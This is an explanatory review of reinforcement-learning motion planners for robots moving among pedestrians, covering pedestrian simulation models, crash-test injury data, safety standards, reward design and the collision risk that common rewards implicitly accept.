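# Safe robot navigation among pedestrians with reinforcement learning

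## The robot's task and why pedestrians make it hard

To navigate safely among pedestrians, a mobile robot must reach its destination without hitting anyone or standing still indefinitely. Delivery robots do this on sidewalks, service robots in hospital corridors and lobbies, and cleaning robots in stations and shops. Such robots often have two layers of navigation software. A global planner draws a route on a map, and a local motion planner (the planner) turns the latest sensor readings into a velocity command many times a second and responds to anything that moves. Researchers increasingly build the planner with reinforcement learning. A neural network steers a simulated robot through simulated crowds, and a training algorithm adjusts the network according to a score, so what the network learns about people comes from the simulated ones.

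### What the robot senses and commands

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, describe a planner for a commercial service robot 70 centimetres wide. The robot steers by turning its two drive wheels at different speeds, so it cannot move sideways. The planner's network receives 127 numbers sixty times a second. Seven describe the robot: the distance and direction of its goal, its speed and turning rate, its preferred speed and its radius. Each of up to fifteen pedestrians adds eight more, including position, velocity and an estimate of the time left before contact. The network outputs a forward speed between 0 and 1 metre per second and a turning rate of at most 46 degrees per second in either direction. The robot never reverses, because its laser scanner and cameras face forward. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has the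 same restriction for the same reason.

A robot that relies on a list of pedestrians' positions and velocities needs other software to find and track them. Tracking becomes unreliable in dense crowds because people hide one another from the sensors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore do not use such a list in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*. Their four-legged robot feeds laser and depth-camera data directly to its networks and computes a new command 50 times a second.

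### The task as a decision process

The usual mathematical form is a partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s_t$: where everybody is, how fast they move, where they want to go. The robot receives an observation $o_t$, which covers only part of that state. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns probabilities to the possible actions $a_t$, here velocity commands. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action, and the simulator issues a reward $r_t$: positive for progress, say, and strongly negative for a collision. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected discounted return,

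$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Malmir and colleagues use 0.995. At 60 steps a second, a collision 3.3 seconds ahead counts a little over a third as much as one happening now, and anything ten seconds away hardly matters. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows its current policy. It is high when the robot is on an open floor with the goal within reach, and low when the robot is between two people who are closing in.

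The task is partially observable because sensors have a limited range, people's bodies block the view, and some quantities can't be sensed at all. *SPLC* (2026) counts a person's destination, preferred velocity and heading among the unobservable parts of the state.

### Learning by trial in simulation

Most of the planners described here learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, it runs the current policy in many simulated worlds, adding some randomness to the commands so that the robot keeps trying variations. It then estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each action, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted. In the second phase, it adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage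 become more probable and the others less probable.

The difficulty is step size. A batch of experience describes the policy that produced it, and a large change to the policy on the strength of one batch can ruin it. PPO removes the incentive for large changes. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, it maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right].$$

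With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Training takes a large amount of experience. Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated rooms in parallel and collected 320,000 steps per round. They trained the policy they evaluated for 2,500 rounds, equivalent to roughly 150 days of robot driving, in about nine hours on one graphics processor. No one could gather that much experience among real people, especially with a policy that bumps into them early in training, so training depends on simulated pedestrians.

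### Two models of a walking person

Two pedestrian models supply most of these crowds. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated a walker as a body under forces that stand for motives. Slightly simplified, person $i$ accelerates according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf v_i}{dt}=\frac{v_i^{0}\mathbf e_i-\mathbf v_i}{\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf f_{ij}+\sum_{B}\mathbf f_{iB}+\text{fluctuations}.$$

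The first term pulls the walker back towards a desired speed $v_i^0$ in the direction $\mathbf e_i$ of the goal, within a relaxation time $\tau$ of about half a second. The sums are repulsions from other people and from walls, and the last term is random. Suppose two people approach each other in a corridor, slightly out of line. At five metres the repulsion is negligible, but it grows exponentially as they get closer. Because they are out of line, part of the repulsion points sideways and both paths bend outwards. After they pass, the goal term straightens their paths. If they meet exactly head-on, the repulsion has no sideways part, and only the random term can determine which way each person turns. Helbing and Molnár give such cases as one reason for including it.

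ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, works with velocities instead of forces. For each pair of people it computes which relative velocities would bring them into contact within a set time, and then the smallest change of relative velocity that avoids this. Each person must supply half of that change. The velocities that satisfy the demand towards person $j$ form a set $\mathrm{ORCA}_{i|j}$, and person $i$ takes

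$$\mathbf v_i^{\text{new}}=\underset{\mathbf v\,\in\,\mathrm{ORCA}_i}{\arg\min}\ \|\mathbf v-\mathbf v_i^{\text{pref}}\|,\qquad \mathrm{ORCA}_i=D_i\cap\bigcap_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ORCA}_{i|j},$$

where $D_i$ contains the velocities within the person's speed limit. In other words, of all permitted velocities the person picks the one nearest to the preferred one. Put the same two people back in the corridor and let the necessary change be 0.4 metres per second sideways. Each shifts by 0.2 and they pass without hesitation. If one of them is reading a phone and shifts by nothing, half the correction is missing, and the other has to find it at the next step, from closer up.

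ORCA guarantees that no one collides if everyone follows its rule and avoidance is mathematically possible (Sigal, Lin and Moon, 2023, *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*). Real pedestrians are not bound by that rule. Even so, navigation benchmarks still widely use the two models as the basis for their simulations, according to *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026). Either model can also steer the robot itself, so learned planners are often compared against them.

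### People who give way and people who do not

A simulated pedestrian is reactive if the robot is included among the "others" in these formulas. Without that term, the pedestrian is non-reactive and walks as if the robot were absent. Much published testing makes the robot invisible to pedestrians in this way. In the standard circle-crossing test, people start on a circle and walk to the opposite side, even if the robot is in their way.

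Some simulated pedestrians avoid the robot only under certain conditions. Those of Malmir and colleagues respond only when the robot is within two metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them, and they steer around it without slowing down. With ten of them in a ten-metre room, 17.4 per cent of test episodes ended with the robot touching a person. In 94 per cent of those collisions, the robot was inside the pedestrian's field of view. The researchers then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever contact was less than two seconds away, and the collision rate rose to 30.9 per cent because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. In a real hotel lobby, most people would presumably walk around it. Collision rates like these depend heavily on how the simulated pedestrians behave, as well as on the quality of the planner.

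### Why forecasts fail

A planner would not need pedestrians to cooperate if it could predict where they would be. But their destinations are hidden, and a person who seems to be heading for the exit may turn to a ticket machine. Walking speeds also vary. Helbing and Molnár assumed desired speeds with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26. Some people never notice the robot, and people also stop without warning to answer a phone or wait for a child. Malmir and colleagues simulate these stops by giving each pedestrian a 6 per cent chance per second of halting for one to three seconds.

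Current systems have trouble with that last group. *SidewalkBench* (2026) tested nine vision-based navigation models on simulated sidewalks. The models succeeded in only 37.2 per cent of runs on average when there were no pedestrians. The average fell to 17.3 per cent when one non-yielding person approached from the front, and to 19.4 per cent when the person approached from the side. A person overtaking from behind caused no such drop.

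*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that lower forecast error, by the standard measure, did not reliably predict better navigation or more favorable opinions of the robot. In the experiment, 80 people, two at a time, built towers of blocks in a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the tables. The robot used the same controller throughout, with five different ways of handling human movement, from ignoring people to forecasting where they would go with a large neural model. Models that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones, and participants often did not reciprocate the robot's cooperation.

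### Freezing

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reports that nearly every system before 2010, including the museum guide robots of the 1990s, forecast pedestrians' movements first and then planned the robot's path. This approach typically fails when forecast errors make every way forward look unsafe. Suppose a forecast of walking speed is off by a quarter of a metre per second. After four seconds, the person may be a metre from the predicted spot. A planner that allows for twice that error, two metres in each direction, blocks four metres of floor along the person's path. With a dozen people, the blocked stretches merge, and the robot stops or dithers from side to side. Trautman, Ma and colleagues call this the freezing robot problem in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*.

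*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) summarises the argument that a robot can freeze even with perfect knowledge of everyone's path, because a dense crowd contains no gap until somebody makes one. People get through by edging forward and counting on others to shift a little. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot represent this. Trautman's group built a planner that forecasts the robot's path and the people's paths jointly. In the group's 2013 crowd trials, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the joint planner, and a simple reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

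Anticipating cooperation unfreezes the robot if people do cooperate, but Stratton's participants frequently did not. Reinforcement learning has not eliminated the problem either. Shen, Ou and colleagues' (2026) survey of 138 works, *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, devotes a separate category to methods that keep learned planners from freezing. Discouraging delay too strongly can also lead to collisions. The planner of Malmir and colleagues ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of episodes but had a collision rate of 17.4 per cent. They think the most plausible cause of both figures is their reward, which punished a timeout as severely as a collision, and they regard a temporary stop as the safer failure among real people.

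### Distribution shift

A learned planner has a weakness that ORCA does not. Its behaviour is only as good as its training in situations like the current one. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) deliberately created such a shift by changing only the size of the crowd. They trained planners among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a simulated arena three metres square and tested them with up to 21. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

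| Planner | 11 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| SARL, a widely used learned planner from 2019 | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| ORCA, given everyone's exact position and velocity | 95.2% | 74.8% |

ORCA is not trained, so its 20-point loss shows how much harder the fuller arena is in itself. A variant of Zhang and colleagues' planner isolates the effect of unfamiliarity more clearly. Its network had a fixed number of input slots for neighbours, and the slots beyond the sixteenth had held a constant filler value throughout training. It succeeded in 94.8 per cent of episodes with 15 pedestrians, but in only 25.4 per cent with 17, when one of those slots represented a pedestrian for the first time. With a cap on the number of filled slots, the same planner still succeeded in 94.0 per cent. Results from inside the training range would not have distinguished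 the two versions. Crowd size is easy to change and count, but it is harder to quantify a change in how people behave, such as the change from ORCA's rule that each agent does half of the avoiding to the behaviour of people in a real station concourse.

### Three things called an ensemble

The methods for handling these difficulties are all called "ensembles", and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about safety. One kind of ensemble is a population of pedestrian policies. Developers train one robot policy among simulated people who follow different rules, so that it does not learn to rely on one kind of pedestrian behavior. Sigal and colleagues, for example, mixed ORCA and social force walkers. This population exists only in the simulator and is not part of the deployed robot.

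A network ensemble is several copies of the robot's network, each trained separately, that run in parallel on the robot and receive the same observation. When their outputs disagree, the situation is probably unlike those in training. This disagreement is a warning signal and does not by itself change how the robot moves.

The word may also refer to a set of robot policies with a supervisor that picks one at a time. Shen and colleagues describe a system that switches policies depending on how close moving obstacles are. It uses a simple feedback controller in easy situations, a learned planner in complex ones and a safety-oriented policy in emergencies. A robot can have any of these capabilities without the others. For example, a planner trained among a hundred kinds of pedestrian may still be unable to notice when it meets a new kind.

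### The order of the work

To make a planner safe, designers first have to specify which contacts and delays are tolerable, and how often. They need this requirement to define the reward and to decide whether the planner passes a test. They then choose simulated pedestrians and train the planner among them. Since no selection of simulated pedestrians covers everyone in a real hall, the robot also needs a way to detect people who behave erratically and situations its network was not trained on. When it detects either, it needs to switch to a more cautious fallback controller that does not simply freeze. Finally, designers have to test the planner, detector and fallback together, among pedestrians that were not used in training.

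## Turning a safety requirement into a reward

A safety requirement for a robot among pedestrians has to rule out contact, contact hard enough to injure, and closeness that alarms people without contact. Engineers can express all three in physical units, but a reinforcement learning algorithm accepts only a single number, the reward, at each time step. Someone therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize a bruise or a near miss relative to a late delivery. That decision largely determines how much risk the trained robot takes.

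### What a collision does to a person

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility device into two crash dummies. One represented a child aged three to five (1 metre tall, 15 kilograms) and the other an average adult man. The device weighed 60 kilograms, similar to a commercial delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger.

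| Impact speed | Child: head injury score | Adult: risk of shin fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 33.2% |

The head injury score measures how violently the head accelerates over 15 milliseconds. The car industry accepts scores up to 500, and 549 corresponds to a 14 per cent chance of serious injury. At 3.1 metres per second, blows to the child's chest carried a 32 per cent risk of serious injury from the lighter device and a 51 per cent risk from the heavier one. That top speed is fast for a service robot, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 would collide at a closing speed of 2.9.

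Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that an impact speed below 1.5 metres per second keeps the risk under 5 per cent. This holds for serious injuries to the child dummy's head, neck and chest, but the adult dummy's shin had a fracture risk above 5 per cent even at 1.0 metre per second, and people over 70 break bones more easily than the dummy's figures imply. Falls are a separate danger. When the child dummy fell and hit the concrete, the fall would probably have caused a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the speed of the original impact made little difference. A dummy cannot catch its balance, so these trials show how bad a fall can be but not how often a bump causes one.

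### What the standards ask for

ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, offers two ways of keeping them safe, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) summarises. One is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before an impact. The other permits contact, provided the energy transferred stays below a threshold for the part of the body concerned. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest permitted force on that part, $k$ its stiffness, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of robot and body part, the second rule limits the speed to

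$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r+m_h}.$$

The formula helps explain why, in Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, increasing the robot's weight above about 20 kilograms hardly affects the risk of head injury. In a collision with the child dummy's head, which weighs 2.7 kilograms, $\mu$ is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot and 2.7 for a 200-kilogram one, so a tenfold increase in weight lowers the permitted speed by only about 5 per cent. Speed and padding affect the risk far more. In the same simulations, a rubber cover cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82 per cent.

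Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour (ISO, 2014). That is 5.6 metres per second, almost twice the speed of the fastest crash test, so it should be read as a limit on the standard's scope rather than as a safe speed. In June 2026 a second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its final approval stage. ISO's 2024 draft has clauses on collisions, braking, speed control and object sensing, and an annex with an example method for evaluating braking distance. Its scope sets no weight limit. It defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk but gives no number, so manufacturers have to work one out for each robot and place. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a similar objection from the technology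 policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of human–robot collaboration.

Sidewalk rules limited speed to between 6 and 8 kilometres per hour (1.7 to 2.2 metres per second) in 2021, according to Paez-Granados and Billard. A robot that obeys such a limit can still exceed the maximum impact speed they recommend, even if it hits someone who is standing still.

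Force measurements can catch problems that a speed limit misses. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a park-cleaning robot that aimed for 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself. Under remote control, the same robot went faster and hit with more than the acceptable force. A second cleaning robot, built for underpasses, detected test objects and stopped in time in a trial modelled on the cleaning-robot standard IEC 63327. Such trials test sensors and brakes, but not how the planner behaves among walking people.

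### The distance needed to stop

Keeping far enough away to stop requires a distance that depends on both parties. Let the robot drive at $v_r$, react after a delay $t_d$ and brake at a constant rate $a$, while a person approaches at $v_h$. The gap between them must be at least

$$S=\underbrace{v_r t_d+\frac{v_r^2}{2a}}_{\text{robot}}+\underbrace{v_h\left(t_d+\frac{v_r}{a}\right)}_{\text{person}}.$$

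At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot covers 0.45 metres before the brakes engage and 0.75 metres while braking, a total of 1.2 metres in 1.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.8 metres in that time. The table repeats the calculation for lower speeds.

| Robot's speed | Robot covers | Person covers | Gap needed |
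|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.8 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 1.1 m |

The person's movement accounts for the larger share of the distance in every row. The calculation leaves out sensor error, for which the industrial specification adds a margin. The specification also assumes a faster walking speed, 1.6 metres per second by default. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) applies that speed to a robot arm that needs 0.53 seconds to react and stop, and allows 0.85 metres for the person's movement alone. At that speed, the distance in the first row of the table rises to 3.3 metres.

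No robot can keep 3 metres from everybody in a busy corridor, but it doesn't need to, because someone walking away or alongside it adds nothing to the person's share of that distance. A planner can use this only if it accounts for the direction people are moving as well as their distance.

Alarm is harder to calculate, so researchers generally ask people about it. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten participants walked towards an oncoming robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. Afterwards they rated their general comfort, the smoothness of the robot's movement, the distance it kept and its speed. People cannot fill in questionnaires throughout a training run of many millions of steps, so the usual reward uses distance in place of all four ratings.

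### The standard reward

SARL, short for socially attentive reinforcement learning, uses a reward with goal, collision and discomfort terms. With $d_t$ for the smallest gap between the robot's body and anyone else's during the last time step, the reward is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}-0.25 & \text{if } d_t<0 \quad\text{(collision)}\\ -0.1+d_t/2 & \text{if } 0\le d_t<0.2 \quad\text{(discomfort)}\\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

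Distances are in metres. A robot that passes someone with 10 centimetres to spare loses 0.05 at each step it stays that close, and five such steps add up to the penalty for a collision. The discomfort term shrinks to zero at 20 centimetres, so the reward doesn't jump at that boundary. An earlier version, in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018), had a much flatter slope of 0.05 per metre, so the penalty was nearly the same at 1 centimetre as at 19.

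The formula leaves out much of the physical requirement. The penalty for contact is 0.25 whether the robot brushes a sleeve at walking pace or strikes a child at 3 metres per second. The discomfort term starts at 0.2 metres, a fifteenth of the gap the robot needs to stop for an oncoming walker. By then a collision may be unavoidable, so the network has to learn from experience, through its value function, that the danger began two seconds earlier.

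Even so, later work uses the same constants. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) starts from exactly this formula and adds a term for smooth paths. Its evaluation counts any approach within 0.5 metres as discomfort, but the distance term does not penalise approaches between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Other planners enlarge the discomfort distance around people who move unpredictably.

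### What successive planners see and choose

The networks have changed much more than the reward. The line begins with CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), which a group at MIT designed for pairs. Its network sees the robot's own state and one neighbour's position, velocity and radius, and it estimates the value of that joint situation. To act, the planner runs through a set of candidate velocities $u$, imagines the world a moment $\Delta t$ later for each, and picks

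$$u^*=\arg\max_u\; R(s,u)+\gamma^{\Delta t\, v_{\text{pref}}}\,V(\hat s_u),$$

where $v_{\text{pref}}$ is the robot's preferred speed and $\hat s_u$ the imagined next situation. To imagine it, CADRL assumes that the neighbour keeps walking in a straight line. Training converged with $\Delta t$ at one second, which is long enough for a real person to have reacted to the robot.

Everett and colleagues, from the same group, removed this look-ahead. Their network reads any number of neighbours into a fixed-size memory, one at a time from farthest to nearest, so the nearest person has the strongest influence. The network outputs a probability for each of eleven combinations of speed and heading change.

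SARL went back to scoring candidate velocities but changed how the network represents a crowd. It encodes each person $i$'s relation to the robot and to the people around them as a vector $h_i$. A small network gives each person a score, and the scores are converted into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. The crowd is then represented by the weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_i h_i$. Someone about to cross the robot's path should receive a large weight, and someone leaving the room almost none.

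Graph planners represent the robot and the people as nodes and their influence on one another as links, including links between successive moments. Transformer planners model the same relations with stacked attention layers. Zhou and colleagues note that such networks capture who affects whom across space and time but often still choose from a coarse set of actions. Their own planner uses an attention-based graph and outputs a continuous velocity. It is hard to say how much each of these designs contributed to safety. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compared more than 100 learned systems and found no uniform way of evaluating them. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, list limited safety guarantees as a weakness of direct policy learning, regardless of the network.

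A result from 2026 also counts against the idea that more elaborate networks are safer. The planner of Zhang and colleagues, whose dense-crowd results appear above, is an ordinary feedforward network. Its inputs are the nearest pedestrians, sorted by distance, and a few summary figures for the crowd. When the researchers stopped sorting the pedestrians, collision-free success among 11 people fell from 96.2 to 39.0 per cent. They attribute the decline of attention-based planners in dense crowds to dilution, because attention weights must add up to one and each additional bystander can take some weight from the person who matters. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared whole planners and did not test the effect of dilution separately.

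### The collision risk a reward accepts

The reward implies an exchange rate between delay and collisions. Suppose the robot reaches a stream of people and can pass now, with a probability $p$ of hitting someone, or wait for a clear gap. A collision ends the episode, so it costs the penalty and also the goal reward. Passing now is worth

$$(1-p)\cdot 1-p\cdot 0.25=1-1.25\,p.$$

If waiting discounts the value of the goal to 0.9, passing is the better choice as long as $p$ is below $0.1/1.25$, or 8 per cent. In CADRL's formula, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, a one-second wait produces this discount. A robot that maximises this reward will therefore take up to an 8 per cent chance of hitting a person to save one second.

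The 8 per cent threshold is the highest collision risk the robot accepts. Not every pass is that risky, so its collision rate will be lower. For a penalty $c$, the threshold is $0.1/(1+c)$, shown in the middle column below. The last column applies when no clear gap ever comes and the alternative is to stand still until time runs out, which gives zero reward under SARL. The robot then moves only if $p$ is below $1/(1+c)$.

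| Collision penalty | Passes now instead of waiting if risk is below | Passes instead of never moving if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Even a threshold of 0.9 per cent is too high for a robot that passes hundreds of people a day. Lowering it to one in a million would require a penalty about 100,000 times the goal reward. This is one reason some designers enforce hard limits outside the reward.

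### Why a larger penalty brings timeouts

The last column shows the problem with raising only the penalty. In a dense crowd, every way forward may carry some risk, say 10 per cent. With a penalty of 0.25, moving is worth 0.875 and standing still is worth 0. With a penalty of 10, moving is worth −0.1, so the best policy is to stand still until the episode times out, and a training algorithm that works properly will learn that policy.

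Training can also lead the robot to freeze even where passing cautiously would bring more reward. Early on, the robot is clumsy, and most of its attempts to pass people end in contact. With a large penalty, these attempts have strongly negative advantages, so the robot soon stops trying to pass anyone and collects too little experience to discover that a more skilful attempt would succeed. Zhang and colleagues note that large collision penalties tend to encourage freezing, and give this as a reason for adding another kind of signal.

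Penalizing timeouts too discourages the robot from standing still, but it can make the robot too willing to risk a collision. Suppose a timeout carries the same penalty $c$ as a collision, and ignore discounting. If there is no clear gap and moving leads to a collision with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1-(1+c)p$ for moving and $-c$ for standing still. Moving is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 1, so the robot should attempt any passage that is not certain to end in a collision. Malmir and colleagues' planner had a reward of this type, and it had many collisions and almost no timeouts, which is consistent with this calculation.

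### Rewards that account for crowding and speed

Zhang and colleagues kept the collision penalty and added a signal that responds before contact. They score each situation with a potential $\Phi$, which falls with the distance to the goal and with every pedestrian inside the robot's intimate or personal zone, two distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall's work on how closely people tolerate one another. At each step the robot receives the change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps these payments add up to

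$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because everything in between cancels. Moving into someone's personal space costs the robot at once, and moving out again repays it, so the signal guides learning without adding a lasting charge for being in a crowd. The proof that such a signal leaves the best policy unchanged requires a fully observed world, which a robot's is not. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a training aid with no guarantee attached.

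They also scale the pedestrian part of the potential down as more people surround the robot, so that the penalty from a crowd of twenty doesn't outweigh the goal. The effect appears only in crowds larger than those in training. Among 11 pedestrians, the full signal raised collision-free success by just 0.4 points. Among 21, it raised success from 79.6 to 86.4 per cent, while the signal without crowd scaling reached only 80.4. Without the signal, success had a standard deviation of 6.7 points over five training runs, nearly as large as this gain, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

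The new reward did not make the robot freeze. The robot was stationary less than 1 per cent of the time, and it reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of episodes at every crowd size. With 21 pedestrians, however, it touched somebody and then carried on to the goal in roughly one episode in eight, which is still far from meeting a requirement of no contact.

*Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other omission, the lack of any term for speed. It surrounds each simulated person with a penalty zone that stretches in the direction of the person's motion relative to the robot. If both stand still, the penalty begins at the usual 0.2 metres. If two bodies of half a metre's radius approach head-on at 1.5 metres per second each, the penalty begins at a gap of about 3.2 metres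 and nearly equals the collision penalty at 2.5. The researchers chose 2.5 metres as the distance at which both parties can still stop, given a reaction time of half a second. The zone also narrows slightly at the sides, so that passing alongside still incurs little penalty.

They trained four planners twice, once with the distance-based reward and once with their velocity-based reward, among five pedestrians who followed ORCA but did not always notice the robot. Each test used 500 random crossings in a 12-metre square. In the table, the first figure is for the distance-based reward and the second is for the velocity-based one. Time to collision, averaged over the tests, is the shortest time in which the robot and a person would have met if both had continued in a straight line.

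| Planner | Success, 5 people | Success, 20 people | Time to collision, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 89% → 90% | 32% → 34% | 3.6 → 4.3 s |
| LSTM-RL (reads neighbours in sequence) | 99% → 97% | 34% → 42% | 2.8 → 2.7 s |
| SARL | 98% → 99% | 44% → 59% | 3.3 → 3.8 s |
| SOADRL (has an extra input for fixed obstacles) | 88% → 92% | 34% → 25% | 3.6 → 4.3 s |

SARL gained the most from the velocity-based reward, but only in crowds larger than those it had trained with. SOADRL got worse in those crowds. Maddumage and colleagues suspected that SOADRL had not learned to use its obstacle input because it had trained in an empty hall, so they trained it further among fixed obstacles. It then did slightly better with the velocity-based reward than without it among 10 or 15 people, but not among 20. The success rate counts both collisions and timeouts as failures, so SARL's 15-point gain may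 be partly fewer collisions and partly fewer timeouts. The longer times to collision suggest that the robot did keep a safer margin in three of the four cases.

However well designers choose its terms, the reward sets only how much risk is worth taking. The network learns how risky each move is from the simulated pedestrians. Suppose that in a certain kind of near miss, simulated people step aside nine times out of ten, but real people do so only five times out of ten. A pass that the robot learned to treat as a 2 per cent risk then carries a 10 per cent risk. Under SARL's constants, the robot should wait when the risk is that high, but it will go because it still estimates the risk at 2 per cent.

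## Training against one pedestrian model

Most developers have taken their simulated pedestrians from a single source. The usual choices are ORCA, the social force model, recordings of real pedestrians, and self-play, in which every agent in the simulator runs the robot's policy. Training with a single source takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it rewards the network for whatever works on that one kind of pedestrian, including behavior that fails with real people.

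### What ORCA and social force pedestrians teach

For years, ORCA was the default pedestrian model. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues noted in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) that most recent work on learned planners used it for both training and testing. ORCA pedestrians avoid one another reliably, and a robot driven by ORCA can demonstrate how to cross a crowd. According to Sigal and colleagues, SARL's network imitates such demonstrations before it learns by trial and error. The demonstrations and the simulated pedestrians therefore both follow ORCA.

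The trouble is that ORCA pedestrians make up for a robot that does nothing. Let $u$ be the change in relative velocity that avoids a collision. If the robot supplies none of its half, the pedestrian supplies half of whatever is still missing at each step. After $n$ steps the pedestrian has contributed

$$u\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{2^n}\right)=u\,(1-2^{-n}),$$

which is 94 per cent of the necessary change after four steps, or one second at four steps a second. This is a simplification, because the necessary change grows as the two get closer. But it shows how a network can collect most of the reward in an ORCA crowd with little avoidance of its own.

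Pedestrians in the social force model back away more strongly as a robot gets closer, so a robot they can see may learn to clear a path by driving at them. In the model's favour, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that its crowds are harder to cross than ORCA's and require more skill from the robot. A later variant, the headed social force model, also tracks which way each person faces and limits sideways and backward steps, which makes their paths smoother and more lifelike.

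In either kind of crowd, every pedestrian avoids others in the same way. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add that such simulators usually give each pedestrian the exact positions of all its neighbours. A robot trained in these simulators has never encountered a pedestrian who notices it late, or two pedestrians who respond to it differently.

### A robot that drives straight ahead

Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested two deliberately crude robots to find out how much skill a robot needs to cross an ORCA crowd. One drove straight towards its goal and stopped whenever a person came within 20 centimetres. The other had no sensors and never stopped. Between 5 and 49 simulated people kept crossing a circle, and each robot made 100 attempts at each crowd size.

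Among ORCA pedestrians, both crude robots reached the goal sooner on average than a robot controlled by ORCA, at every crowd density. The ORCA robot takes half the responsibility for avoiding each collision and chooses the best velocity for the next moment without considering the whole path. The crude robots stay on the shortest path and leave the pedestrians to walk around them.

The advantage disappeared among social force pedestrians. The robot that stopped near people no longer reached its goal once the density passed about 0.2 people per square metre, and the blind robot collided in more than 70 per cent of cases. A robot that cannot sense people can still cross an ORCA crowd quickly, so a fast crossing is weak evidence that a planner can avoid them.

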